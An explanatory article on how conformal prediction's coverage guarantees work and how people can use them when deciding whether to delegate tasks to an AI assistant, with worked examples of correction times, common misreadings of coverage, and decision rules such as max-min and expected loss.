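# How people use guaranteed uncertainty bounds when deciding whether to delegate a task to an AI assistant

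## Delegating a task and what a coverage guarantee promises

AI assistants can draft reports, repair programs and sort mailboxes, but people must decide whether to delegate a task before they can inspect the output. A forecast of how well the assistant will do can help if it comes with a reliable measure of how wrong it may be. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed from the late 1990s, provides this measure. Developers use it to turn a record of past forecasting errors into a list or range of possible outcomes. The coverage guarantee is a mathematically proven result that these lists and ranges contain the true outcome at no less than a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

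The proof requires no knowledge of the assistant's inner workings, which makes the method attractive for systems that nobody can analyse directly. But a person may misunderstand the rate, or understand it and still delegate the wrong tasks, so the value of such bounds depends partly on psychology.

### Delegation, advice and reliance

Delegating a task means handing it to an AI system before seeing its output, instead of doing it oneself. A person taking advice sees the system's suggestion first, then decides with both the suggestion and the case in view. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) studied advice. Its participants labelled photographs, online comments or names in sentences, and some also saw a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a stated rate. A participant who distrusted the list could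 look harder at the photograph. A person deciding whether to delegate a report cannot check it this way, because the assistant has not written it yet. They can read the draft later, but by then they have already waited for it, and reading it takes more time.

Cresswell and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a learned policy assigns some cases to the machine and others to a human expert. Because the person doesn't make that choice, the results are only indirect evidence of how people decide whether to delegate.

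Reliance is broader than delegation. It is the extent to which a person's decisions follow an automated system, whether the person delegates to it or adopts its advice. It can be measured as the share of tasks the person delegates or, when the system shows prediction sets, as the adoption rate, which is the share of cases in which the person picks an answer from the set.

Appropriate reliance means relying on a system where it does better than the person and not where it does worse, so it depends on which tasks a user delegates as well as how many. Suppose an assistant would do better than its users on six tasks out of ten, and two users each delegate six tasks. One delegates exactly those six, while the other delegates the four on which the assistant is worse and two more. They rely on the assistant equally often, but only the first user's reliance is appropriate. *Conformal Prediction and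 Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) lists both kinds of error among the risks of AI, since people may become over-reliant on it or irrationally under-rate it. A bound on the assistant's performance describes only how the assistant would do. The user still needs some idea of how the task would go without it, and deciding whether to delegate based on both is a separate problem.

### What there is to forecast

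The outcome worth forecasting depends on the job. Sometimes the user cares only whether the assistant succeeds, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests. The prediction set then usually contains "success", "failure" or both, and a set containing both means that neither can be ruled out at the chosen rate. When an assistant has access to files and accounts, the concern is which action it will take, so the set is a list of actions such as "archive, ask first, delete". With drafting work, the assistant may nearly always return something usable, but the amount of correction needed varies. The outcome is then the number of minutes spent correcting the draft, and the bound is a prediction interval, a range of numbers that contains the true value at a stated rate.

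In all of these cases, the forecaster can be separate from the assistant. Textbook examples usually apply conformal prediction to a model's own answers, such as a classifier's guesses at what a photograph shows. For delegation, the "true answer" is what the assistant actually does. Any model can serve as the forecaster, even a crude one that guesses from facts available beforehand, such as the length of the brief, the topic, and the number of sources the report must draw on.

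A user could also get a calibrated probability, which matches how often the event happens among cases given that probability. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a weather service that makes 50 forecasts with a chance of rain between 70% and 80%. If it rains on 38 of those days, the forecasts look about right, but if it rains on only 20, nobody should trust them. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that the raw confidence figures of neural networks often aren't calibrated. The most thorough corrections, which enforce calibration within many overlapping groups at once, need more data than is practical when there are many possible labels. Conformal prediction can start from the same unreliable figures because it uses them only to rank outcomes from most to least expected.

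### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002 and lets developers train the forecasting model only once. In this invented example, an assistant drafts reports, a user corrects them, and a log records how many minutes each correction took.

1. A developer fits a forecasting model f on older tasks. For a task with known features x, the forecast f(x) is a number of minutes. After this step the model stays fixed.
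2. The developer chooses a score s(x, y), a number that grows as the outcome y agrees less with the forecast. For times, a common choice is the size of the error, s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|.
3. A calibration set of n past tasks with known outcomes, none of which played a part in fitting the model, supplies n scores. Here n = 99.
4. The developer picks an error rate α and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With α = 0.1 this gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the 90th smallest error is, say, 12 minutes.
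5. For a new task, the set contains every outcome whose score is at most q. A forecast of 20 minutes therefore becomes the interval from 8 to 32 minutes.

When the outcome is a label, the same method produces a set of labels. The score can be one minus the probability the model gives a label. If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A task with probabilities of 0.8 for success and 0.2 for failure gets the set {success}, while a task with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels.

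The coverage guarantee can hold even when the model is bad because the argument for it uses only ranks. The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the past and new cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging population are exchangeable, but the cases may not be if a developer updates the assistant halfway through.

Under exchangeability, the new task's error, which is still unknown, is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when sorted with the 99 old errors from smallest to largest. The threshold is the 90th smallest old error. The new error lies within it if its rank is 90 or less, because at most 89 old errors are then smaller, and outside it otherwise. The new error therefore has a 90% chance of lying within the threshold. Ties between errors can only raise that chance.

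The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new task along with the n past ones. With ten past tasks and a 90% target, a naive developer would take the 9th smallest error, but the new error falls within that with probability only 9/11, or 82%. The formula gives ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so the developer takes the largest of the ten errors and gets coverage of 10/11, about 91%. With eight past tasks, the formula requires a ninth error, which does not exist, so the method returns an infinite interval. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two errors tie, so on average the method is hardly more cautious than the developer wanted.

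The argument does not require f to be accurate. A useless f makes large errors on the calibration set, which widens the interval but keeps coverage at 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which the scores are random noise and the prediction set is a random sample of the possible labels, large enough to reach the stated rate. Two bounds with the same guarantee can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are. For example, a user may find an interval of 8 to 32 minutes useful, but probably not one of 0 to 300 minutes.

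The choice of score also determines whether the interval's width varies between tasks. With the plain error as the score, every task gets the same 12 minutes on either side of the prediction, whether it is a one-page memo or a survey of forty sources. A developer can instead train a second model u(x) to estimate the likely size of the error, and use |y − f(x)| / u(x) as the score. The interval is then f(x) ± q·u(x). If q is 1.5, a task with u = 4 gets 6 minutes on either side and a task with u = 10 gets 15. Both scores give the same coverage guarantee, but the second usually suits a varied set of tasks better.

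### What an average of 90% can hide

The probability in the guarantee is an average over all the tasks that might arrive and all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Actual coverage can be lower for some kinds of task, or with the particular calibration set the developer used.

A 90% coverage guarantee can hold on average across tasks even when coverage is much lower on the hard ones. Suppose that 80% of the reports are easy and 20% are hard, and that an interval of 12 minutes either way is wider than the easy ones need and too narrow for the hard ones. Coverage might be 97.5% on easy reports and 60% on hard reports, which averages to 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. Out of 1,000 reports, the interval misses 20 of the 800 easy ones and 80 of the 200 hard ones, so the hard reports account for 80% of the misses. A user who delegates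 only the hard reports will get 60% coverage.

Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme case, in which marginal coverage is still 90% but the sets always cover people in a group that makes up 90% of the population and never cover anyone else. Milder unevenness is common, and they warn that the simplest score for labels, one minus the model's probability, tends to undercover hard subgroups and overcover easy ones. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) shows that miss rates vary with a classifier's confidence and with how far the classifier departs from the best possible one. The paper's variant of the method concentrates on cases where the classifier is confident and wrong, which are also the cases in which a user would have least warning. On several image datasets, it generally evened out coverage across groups.

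Forecasts of success and failure can have the same problem. If an assistant succeeds at 95% of its tasks, a forecaster that always issues the set {success} has 95% coverage but never predicts a failure. One remedy is to compute separate thresholds from past successes and past failures. With a 90% target, the set then includes "failure" for at least 90% of the tasks that will fail.

Developers can treat kinds of task in the same way. Conditional coverage is coverage that holds within a given group of cases, or for the single case at hand. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that setting a separate threshold for each group guarantees coverage within it, provided the group can be recognised before the outcome is known. If 80 of the 99 past reports were easy and 19 were hard, the threshold is the 73rd smallest of the 80 errors for easy reports and the 18th smallest of the 19 errors for hard ones.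 Hard reports then get a wider interval and their own 90% coverage rate. However, each threshold is based on less data, and any group with fewer than nine past tasks gets an infinite interval at 90% coverage.

For some users, the overall average is the right measure. In a comment under a blog post on the subject, a reader who forecasts health insurance claims in batches said overall error rates made sense for that work, but doubted that coverage over a population should matter much to an individual patient deciding whether to have an invasive test.

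The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a user has only one. Once the threshold is set at 12 minutes, the intervals cover a fixed share of tasks in the long run. This share, the realised coverage, can be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give its distribution for independent tasks from one population and scores without ties. In the report example it is a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the variance is 0.09/101, so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. This distribution implies that roughly 46% of calibration sets of this size lead to realised coverage below 90%, and about 6% to coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set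 gives unusually low coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keep realised coverage between 88% and 92%.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the standard theory encourages complacency about the size of the calibration set. The proof holds for sets of any size, which may suggest that size is unimportant. But the guarantee would describe a clinic's experience only if the staff kept recalibrating with fresh cases, and in practice they calibrate once. The paper demonstrates the problem on images of nine types of colon tissue, with a 90% coverage target. With ten calibration images, 19% of calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, and the shortfall disappeared only at 200 images. The 19% is about what one should expect, because with ten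 images the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage then falls below 85% only if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the distribution, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

A developer can choose a stricter threshold so that realised coverage reaches 90% with high probability, not just on average. In the report example, using the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th would leave about a 2.5% chance of coverage below 90%, but it would widen the interval. This protection requires independent tasks, whereas exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantee.

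### Why no method can guarantee coverage for a single task

Coverage within a group is still an average over the tasks in that group. A user delegating a single report would like a 90% chance that the interval or set for that report contains the actual outcome Y. In general, this means P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for practically every x, where C(x) is the interval or set for a task with features x, and α is 0.1 in this example. No method can achieve this for every possible data distribution unless its intervals are uninformative.

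A brief x may be so detailed that no past task matches it exactly. Correction times may vary smoothly from one brief to the next, so that similar tasks are a good guide. Or they may spike at x, because some phrase in the brief leads the assistant to produce a draft that takes 500 minutes to fix. If a method has 90% coverage at x whatever the truth may be, its interval must include 500 with 90% probability when the spike exists. A log of 99 other tasks looks the same with or without the spike, so the interval must include 500 just as often when the spike does not exist. The same reasoning applies to 5,000 and to every other number.

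Angelopoulos and colleagues turn this into a short proof. They start with a distribution P of tasks in which no exact x has positive probability, then mix in a small chance ε that the task is exactly (x, y). Under the mixture, x has positive probability, so the method must include y in the set at x with probability at least 1 − α. A sample of n tasks contains no planted case with probability at least 1 − nε, so under P the set at x includes y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. As ε shrinks to zero, this bound approaches 1 − α. The set therefore includes each possible y with probability at least 1 − α, and for a numerical outcome it is infinitely long at least that often. For α = 0.1, a method could do as well by ignoring the data and returning every possible outcome nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise.

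In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider the weaker requirement of coverage within every subgroup above a certain size, however its boundaries are drawn. Suppose the user wants 90% coverage in any subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the tasks. A blunt way to get this is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Even if every miss fell into one such subgroup, the misses would make up at most a tenth of it. With 99 past reports, that means using the largest recorded error. Barber and colleagues prove that no method free of assumptions about the distribution does essentially better, as measured by the expected length of the interval.

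The developer has to either settle for coverage over a limited family of groups, such as tasks similar to the present one by some measure, or assume that outcomes vary smoothly with the features. Under the smoothness assumption, some methods approach single-case coverage as data accumulate. That assumption rules out abrupt spikes, so the user has to judge whether the assistant's failures really do vary smoothly.

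### Reading the guarantee as a promise about the case at hand

People who write about conformal prediction sometimes wrongly claim that its guarantee applies to each individual case. Hullman and colleagues note that parts of the applied literature describe split conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty. Jessica Hullman lists this first among the misconceptions in her blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. Her example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that begins by saying each patient is unique and then recommends conformal prediction to address this. Specialists such as Bellotti and Zhao make the mistake too. They explain the method through a patient called John Smith, whose prediction set at the 95% level is {B, D}, and say this means he has disease B or disease D "with 95% probability".

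John Smith's symptoms determine which diseases enter the set, but the 95% does not depend on them. Hullman thinks people confuse this use of individual information with an individual guarantee. In the report example, a user who sees "8 to 32 minutes, 90%" on a hard report and assumes the 90% applies to that report is off by 30 percentage points, because the rate for hard reports is 60%. The error makes the assistant look more predictable than it is on the reports where a surprise is most likely.

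Confidence intervals have the same problem, and it has been documented for much longer. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as a population mean, from a procedure whose ranges contain that quantity in, say, 95% of repeated samples. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the term Fundamental Confidence Fallacy for the conclusion that one computed range contains the quantity with 95% probability. Their deliberately silly counterexample is a procedure that draws two numbers at random, then reports all real numbers as the interval if the first is larger and an empty interval otherwise. The interval contains the quantity half the time, so this is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who sees the result knows for certain whether it is right. Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s,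 considered whether the stated probability could be attached to an interval already computed, and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

His warning had limited effect. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), gave 120 researchers and 442 students of psychology six false statements about a confidence interval, and both groups endorsed more than three on average. The researchers hardly outperformed students who had never had a lesson in statistical inference. The test may overstate the problem because all six statements were false, so a respondent who guessed would look like one with a firm misconception. But Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in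 every group, including clinicians, statisticians and teachers of methodology. Respondents often took confidence intervals as probability ranges for the true value. The review excluded laypeople and did not cover bounds on AI systems, so it gives a reason to expect misreading among people who delegate but does not measure how common it is.

The parallel is imperfect because a population mean is fixed, while the outcome of a future task is still undetermined. On Neyman's view, a computed interval either contains the mean or does not, so the probability that it does is either 0 or 1. For a future task, it makes sense to speak of the chance that this hard report will need between 8 and 32 minutes of correction, but the coverage rate stated with the interval need not equal that chance.

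In the post, Hullman also disagrees with sceptics who dismiss the whole approach because its simplest version guarantees only average coverage. With enough data, the approach can also guarantee coverage for each group or class of outcome. In the report example, the 19 past hard reports are enough for a 90% interval that applies to hard reports alone, although with so few cases the realised coverage would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points.

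## Theory: what a guaranteed bound tells the person deciding

Suppose the user in the report example could write any of the reports in 30 minutes, and the only downside of delegating is the time spent correcting the draft. The choice then depends on how the user weighs likely outcomes against bad ones, so two sensible users can choose differently given the same 90% interval.

### What a forecast is worth

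Statistical decision theory describes a choice by a state S that the person doesn't yet know, the available actions a, and a loss L(a, S) for each combination. For the report, the state is the correction time. Keeping the task costs 30 minutes whatever the state, and delegating it costs the correction time. A signal V is anything the person learns before choosing, such as a probability or an interval. Hullman and colleagues define its value as the expected loss of the best choice without the signal, minus the expected loss of the best choices with it:

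Δ = min_a E[L(a, S)] − E[min_a E[L(a, S) | V]]

Suppose 80% of reports are easy and need 20 minutes of correction on average, while hard ones need 50. A user who can't tell them apart expects to spend 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 minutes correcting each delegated report. That is less than the 30 minutes it takes to do a report themselves, so they delegate everything. If a signal identifies the hard reports, the user can do those themselves, and the expected loss falls to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 minutes, saving 4 minutes per report. If hard reports needed only 28 minutes of correction, the same signal would be just as accurate but save no time, because the user would delegate either way.

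This calculation assumes an ideal user who knows how often each signal goes with each state, so real people can gain at most Δ. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of falling short of Δ. The framework concerns advice, but the distinction also applies to delegation. Suppose the two users from earlier each delegate six tasks out of ten, and the assistant saves 10 minutes on each of the six tasks it does better and loses 10 on each of the other four. The user who delegates the right six saves 60 minutes. The user who delegates the wrong four and two of the right ones loses 20. Both delegate equally often, so the whole 80-minute gap is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell the tasks apart. A third user who delegates only three tasks, all of them suitable, saves 30 minutes and has only reliance loss, which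 comes from relying on the system too much or too little.

The distinction matters because researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that this definition leads to contradictions. When a person using an AI does worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little, yet most of their mistakes may come from accepting wrong AI answers. Judging by hindsight also penalises reasonable choices. A report expected to need 20 minutes of correction may turn out to need an hour, even though delegating it was the right decision on the information available.

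### When a probability settles the choice

For a task that either succeeds or fails, a user who wants the lowest expected loss needs only one number. Let c be the cost of doing the task oneself, r the cost of reviewing the assistant's work, and d the extra cost if that work fails. Delegating costs r + (1 − p)d on average, where p is the probability of success, so it is the better choice when

p > 1 − (c − r)/d.

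Suppose a program takes 30 minutes to repair by hand, and reviewing the assistant's repair takes 5 minutes. If the user notices a failed repair immediately and then does the work by hand, d is 30 and the threshold is about 17%. If the user misses the failure and later loses two hours to it, d is 120 and the threshold is 79%. A 60% success rate therefore justifies delegating in the first case but not the second.

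The user can put a calibrated probability straight into this formula, because the average loss from delegating all the tasks with the same forecast is exactly what the formula predicts. No other way of using the forecast gives a lower expected loss. The user doesn't need to know how the forecaster works or how often each forecast occurs. For correction times, the user needs to know the expected number of minutes, which a calibrated distribution over times would provide.

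Hullman and colleagues stress that this holds only when the person knows nothing relevant that the forecaster lacks. Suppose the forecast for a repair is 85%, above the 79% threshold, but the user knows that the program depends on an in-house library that the assistant handles badly. If repairs involving that library succeed only 40% of the time, delegating takes 5 + 0.6 × 120 = 77 minutes on average, compared with 30 for doing it by hand. The forecast may be perfectly calibrated over the features the forecaster uses and still mislead this user. The loss from relying on the forecast is greatest when the user's private knowledge completely reveals the outcome and the forecaster's features reveal nothing about it.

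One remedy is a forecast that stays calibrated when combined with the person's own prediction, but producing it requires a record of such predictions. If the person has nothing to add, Hullman and colleagues expect full automation to produce the best decisions, though an organisation may keep a person in charge for reasons such as liability.

### What a set leaves open

A prediction set doesn't rank the outcomes it contains, so a person can't use the set alone to calculate which choice has the lowest expected loss. Hullman and colleagues review strategies the person might use instead. Their numerical example can be applied to the assistant that sorts a mailbox. Before seeing any forecast, the user thinks the assistant will archive a given message with probability 1/2, ask first with probability 1/3 and delete it with probability 1/6. The forecaster then issues the set {ask first, delete},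 with 95% coverage. Suppose handling the message takes the user 2 minutes, while delegating it takes no time if the assistant archives it, 1 minute if the assistant asks first, and 4 minutes if the assistant deletes it and the user has to recover it.

Some people use a set to check a judgement they have already made. Hullman and colleagues model this as spreading 95% of belief over the outcomes in the set, in proportion to the person's earlier beliefs, and 5% over the rest. This gives asking first a probability of about 63% and deletion about 32%, so delegating loses the user 1.9 minutes on average, and the user delegates. The calculation wrongly treats 95% as the chance that this particular set contains the actual outcome, and wrongly assumes that the possible sets never overlap. A variant of the model allows for similarity between outcomes, so someone who sees "delete" in the set might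 also worry about "move to spam".

Other people use the set to limit which outcomes they consider. A person who ignores everything outside it and spreads belief evenly over the rest gives deletion a probability of 50%. Delegating then seems to lose them 2.5 minutes, so they keep the message. A cautious person looks only at the worst outcome in the set, a loss of 4 minutes, and also keeps it. Restricting attention can be sensible when there are hundreds of possible outcomes and each takes effort to consider, because the set saves the person most of that work before they look at the case itself.

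To follow the best strategy based on the set alone, a user needs a record of what happened each time that set appeared. If the outcome was deletion in 10% of those cases and asking in 85%, the expected loss from delegating is 1.25 minutes. If it was deletion in 60% and asking in 35%, the expected loss is 2.75 minutes. A user with this record doesn't need the coverage rate, because the record already contains it. Someone who knew how every feature of a message relates to the outcome wouldn't need the set either. Sets are therefore useful to people with incomplete knowledge, and the theory does not identify a single best way for them to minimise expected loss.

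The difficulty is greatest when there are only two outcomes. In the earlier example with a score threshold of 0.7, the user sees {success, failure} whenever the model's probability of success is between 0.3 and 0.7, and {success} whenever it is higher. The first set is always right but gives the user little help. A user who requires at least a 79% chance of success can't tell from {success} whether the model's probability was 0.72 or 0.98. If they delegate whenever they see {success}, the developer's choice of coverage rate sets their cut-off, regardless of how much failure would harm them.

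### Securing a result with high probability

Prediction sets do much better if the person has a different aim. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider someone who wants to secure a level of utility with probability 1 − α. Let a(x) be the action chosen for a task with features x, and u(a, y) the utility of that action if the outcome is y. Each action comes with a utility certificate ν(x), a level that the utility should reach. The certificates must hold at the stated rate,

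Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

and the person wants the average certificate, E[ν(X)], to be as high as possible. For a single task, the highest level that an action reaches with probability 1 − α is its value at risk, a standard measure in finance.

If the person knows only a prediction set C(x) with marginal coverage, the recommended choice is the action with the best worst case within the set:

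a(x) = arg max_a min_{y ∈ C(x)} u(a, y).

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, when α is below one half, this max-min rule protects best against the least favourable distribution consistent with the coverage guarantee. They also prove that someone who knew the whole distribution of outcomes could not secure a higher average certificate than someone who applied the max-min rule to the best-designed sets.

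Given any policy with valid certificates ν(x), let C(x) be the set of outcomes for which the chosen action's utility is at least ν(x). The certificate holds exactly when the outcome lies in this set, so the set has coverage of at least 1 − α. The chosen action gives at least ν(x) for every outcome in the set, so the max-min rule guarantees at least as much utility as the original policy. Conversely, the max-min rule applied to any set with the right coverage produces a valid certificate. In *Certified Decisions*, which concerns confidence sets in econometrics, Andrews and Chen (2025) independently proved a similar result, that any valid bound on the loss of a recommended decision can be matched or improved by minimising the worst-case loss over some confidence set. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) notes the similarity between the two results.

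The result depends on sets designed for the person's own utility, and ordinary conformal intervals usually aren't designed that way. The interval from 8 to 32 minutes guards against corrections that are shorter than forecast as well as longer, but the user has no reason to worry about short ones. A developer could instead calibrate on signed errors, actual time minus forecast. If the 90th smallest of these is 9 minutes, the user gets "at most 29 minutes" at the same 90% rate. The worst case is then below 30 minutes, so the max-min rule favours delegating, which it did not do with the two-sided interval.

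Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, that builds suitable prediction sets from a model's estimated probabilities and a calibration set. It adjusts a single number until the sets reach the required coverage. As with ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the certified utility will be lower.

### Three rules applied to the same intervals

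With the interval from 8 to 32 minutes, a user following the max-min rule compares the worst case of 32 minutes with the 30 minutes for keeping the task, and keeps it. A user who minimises expected loss also needs to know the average correction time inside and outside the interval. If covered reports average 20 minutes and misses average 45, delegating takes an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 45 = 22.5 minutes, well below 30. If covered reports still average 20 minutes, keeping the task is better only when misses average more than 120 minutes.

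A third rule, minimax regret, minimises the largest amount by which the choice could turn out worse than the alternative. Andrews and Chen note that their loss function can represent regret. Within the interval, delegating can be at most 2 minutes worse than keeping the task, while keeping it can be 22 minutes worse than delegating. A user who follows this rule therefore delegates too, with the same information as the cautious user. So even someone who wants a certified worst case must first decide whether to measure it as total time spent or as time lost compared with the alternative.

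| 90% interval and average miss | Max-min rule | Minimax regret | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 32 minutes, 45 minutes | Keep (worst case 32) | Delegate (regret 2 against 22) | Delegate (22.5) |
| 12 to 28 minutes, 45 minutes | Delegate (worst case 28) | Delegate (regret 0 against 18) | Delegate (22.5) |
| 12 to 28 minutes, 600 minutes | Delegate (worst case 28) | Delegate (regret 0 against 18) | Keep (78) |

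In the last row, a miss takes up 600 minutes, perhaps because the assistant sends a client a report with a serious error. The expected time for delegating is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 600 = 78 minutes. Both rules based only on outcomes inside the interval still favour delegating, because the 600-minute miss falls outside it. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that economists study other measures of risk, such as conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst cases, but do not examine them.

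The max-min rule therefore suits a person who needs to stay within a limit a stated fraction of the time, such as a team that promises clients a turnaround time and accepts being late one time in ten. Expected loss suits a user who delegates many small tasks, since the occasional long correction averages out. Someone who fears a rare disaster can use the max-min rule only with a much smaller α. In the last row of the table, delegating breaks even when the chance of a miss is 1 in 58, or about 1.7%. With 99 past reports, an interval at that error rate must extend to the largest error on record, so it will include any disaster in the record.

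Andrews and Chen show how much a guaranteed bound can protect someone who cares about expected loss. An analyst recommends an action and supplies an upper bound on its loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. The decision maker can accept the recommendation or take a safe option with known loss C, and losses run from 0 to 1. If they accept only when the bound is at most C, their expected loss is at most C + α(1 − C). The loss from an accepted action can exceed C only when the bound fails, which happens with probability at most α, and the loss is then at most 1.

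For the report, the safe option is 30 minutes of work. If a delegated report never takes more than 120 minutes, a user who follows this rule with 90% bounds spends at most 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 39 minutes per report on average. If the maximum is 600 minutes, the limit rises to 87 minutes, and reducing α to 1% lowers it to 35.7. The limit holds for any distribution of outcomes, but a user has to know the maximum loss to calculate it.

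### The tasks a person chooses to delegate

A coverage guarantee is an average over all tasks, but a person who uses the bounds to decide what to delegate is affected only by misses among the delegated tasks. Suppose intervals cover the outcome for 90 of 100 tasks, and the user delegates 40. If all ten misses fall among those 40, the intervals cover only 30 of them, or 75%. If the overall miss rate is α and the user delegates a share s of tasks, coverage among the delegated tasks can be as low as 1 − α/s, so the guarantee weakens as the user delegates a smaller share.

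Misses can easily collect among the tasks a user chooses to delegate. A user who delegates the reports with the shortest forecasts picks those that really are quick, but also those whose forecasts are mistakenly low. Small prediction sets have a similar problem. If half of all tasks get the set {success, failure}, which can't be wrong, every miss falls in the other half. With 90% coverage overall, the single-label sets, which look most informative, are then right only 80% of the time.

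*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an example from drug discovery, where scientists follow up only the compounds that a model marks as active. The prediction sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the sets containing only "active" were wrong. If the 1% rate held overall, those sets made up at most about one in thirty of all sets, so their high error rate could go unnoticed in the average.

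Jin and Ren fix this by calibrating only on comparable past cases. For each past case, the method checks whether the selection rule would have chosen it in the new case's place. The cases that pass form a reference set, and the method sets the threshold from their errors alone. If the rule is "delegate when the forecast is under 25 minutes" and 40 of the 99 past reports qualify, a 90% interval uses the 37th smallest of those 40 errors. Jin and Ren prove that coverage then holds among selected tasks for any rule whose result doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases. In their drug-discovery and health-risk applications, ordinary intervals sometimes covered the selected cases too rarely and sometimes more often than necessary.

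A developer can apply this method only if the selection rule is explicit enough to run on old cases. People who delegate partly on instinct or private knowledge of the task don't supply one.

### Guarantees for each action

When the bound itself determines what a person delegates, there is a further complication. A change in the sets changes which tasks the person delegates, and so changes the group in which coverage has to hold. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, address this by requiring the certificates to hold within the group of tasks that receive each action:

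Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a] ≥ 1 − α, for every action a.

If the actions are "delegate" and "keep", the condition for "keep" is trivial when the user knows how long the work will take. The condition for "delegate" requires the sets to cover at least 90% of the tasks that the max-min rule assigns to the assistant, which rules out the 75% in the example above.

The algorithm uses a separate threshold for each action and adjusts them together, because changing one threshold can move tasks from one action to another. With exchangeable data, coverage for every action is at least 1 − α. If the cases are also independent and no scores tie, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the number of actions divided by (n + 1)·P(a), where n is the number of past tasks and P(a) is the share of tasks that receive action a. With two actions, 99 past tasks and 40% of tasks delegated, the excess is at most 5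 percentage points. If the user delegates only 5% of tasks, the maximum excess for delegated tasks rises to 40 points, which is too loose to limit how wide the sets may become.

Part of the earlier equivalence also fails in Zhu and colleagues' analysis. The best sets still lead to a valid policy, but there may be a better policy that no choice of sets would produce. In their example, which closely resembles delegation, one action is moderately good in every case, as doing the work oneself might be, and the other is excellent in a few easy cases and poor in the rest. Someone with full knowledge would take the second action in exactly those easy cases. But the sets have to guarantee coverage for whatever group their own boundaries create, so borderline cases may force wider sets or a return to the safe first action.

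In an experiment with chest X-rays, the method chose among four actions for patients with one of four diagnoses. With a target miss rate of 5%, it was the only method tested that reached the target for every action. Its average certified utility was only slightly below that of Risk-Averse Calibration. Its sets averaged 3.373 labels, compared with 3.252 for Risk-Averse Calibration, so both methods excluded less than one of the four diagnoses on average. It also chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, an action the other methods never selected. In a second experiment with two actions, recommending a film or not, it made far fewer bad recommendations than the alternatives, and its worst-case utility stayed close to that of Risk-Averse Calibration. A computer applied the decision rule in both experiments, and the guarantee would not hold for a person who departs from the rule.

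Even this stronger guarantee averages over easy and hard tasks that receive the same action. Suppose every easy report takes 15 minutes to correct, while a hard one takes 20 minutes in 60% of cases and 200 in the rest. A user who delegates everything, with bounds of 15 and 20 minutes, gets coverage of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%, which meets a 90% target for delegated tasks. The average bound is 16 minutes, against 18 if the user kept the hard reports, so delegating everything also scores better on the measure that Kiyani and colleagues maximise. Yet a delegated hard report takes 92 minutes to correct on average. Preventing this requires separate coverage for hard reports, or a rule that accounts for how far correction times exceed their bounds.

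### Delegating when capability is uneven

Economists and philosophers have also modelled delegation without assuming any particular kind of bound. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies an AI system that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look similar. Tasks lie along a line, and the system has the right answers at randomly scattered points, with λ points per unit of length. It interpolates between these points, and the variance of its error, σ²(x), is largest in the middle of long gaps. Using the system for task x yields 1 − σ²(x)/q, and not using it yields zero. The parameter q is larger when errors do little harm or are easy to catch.

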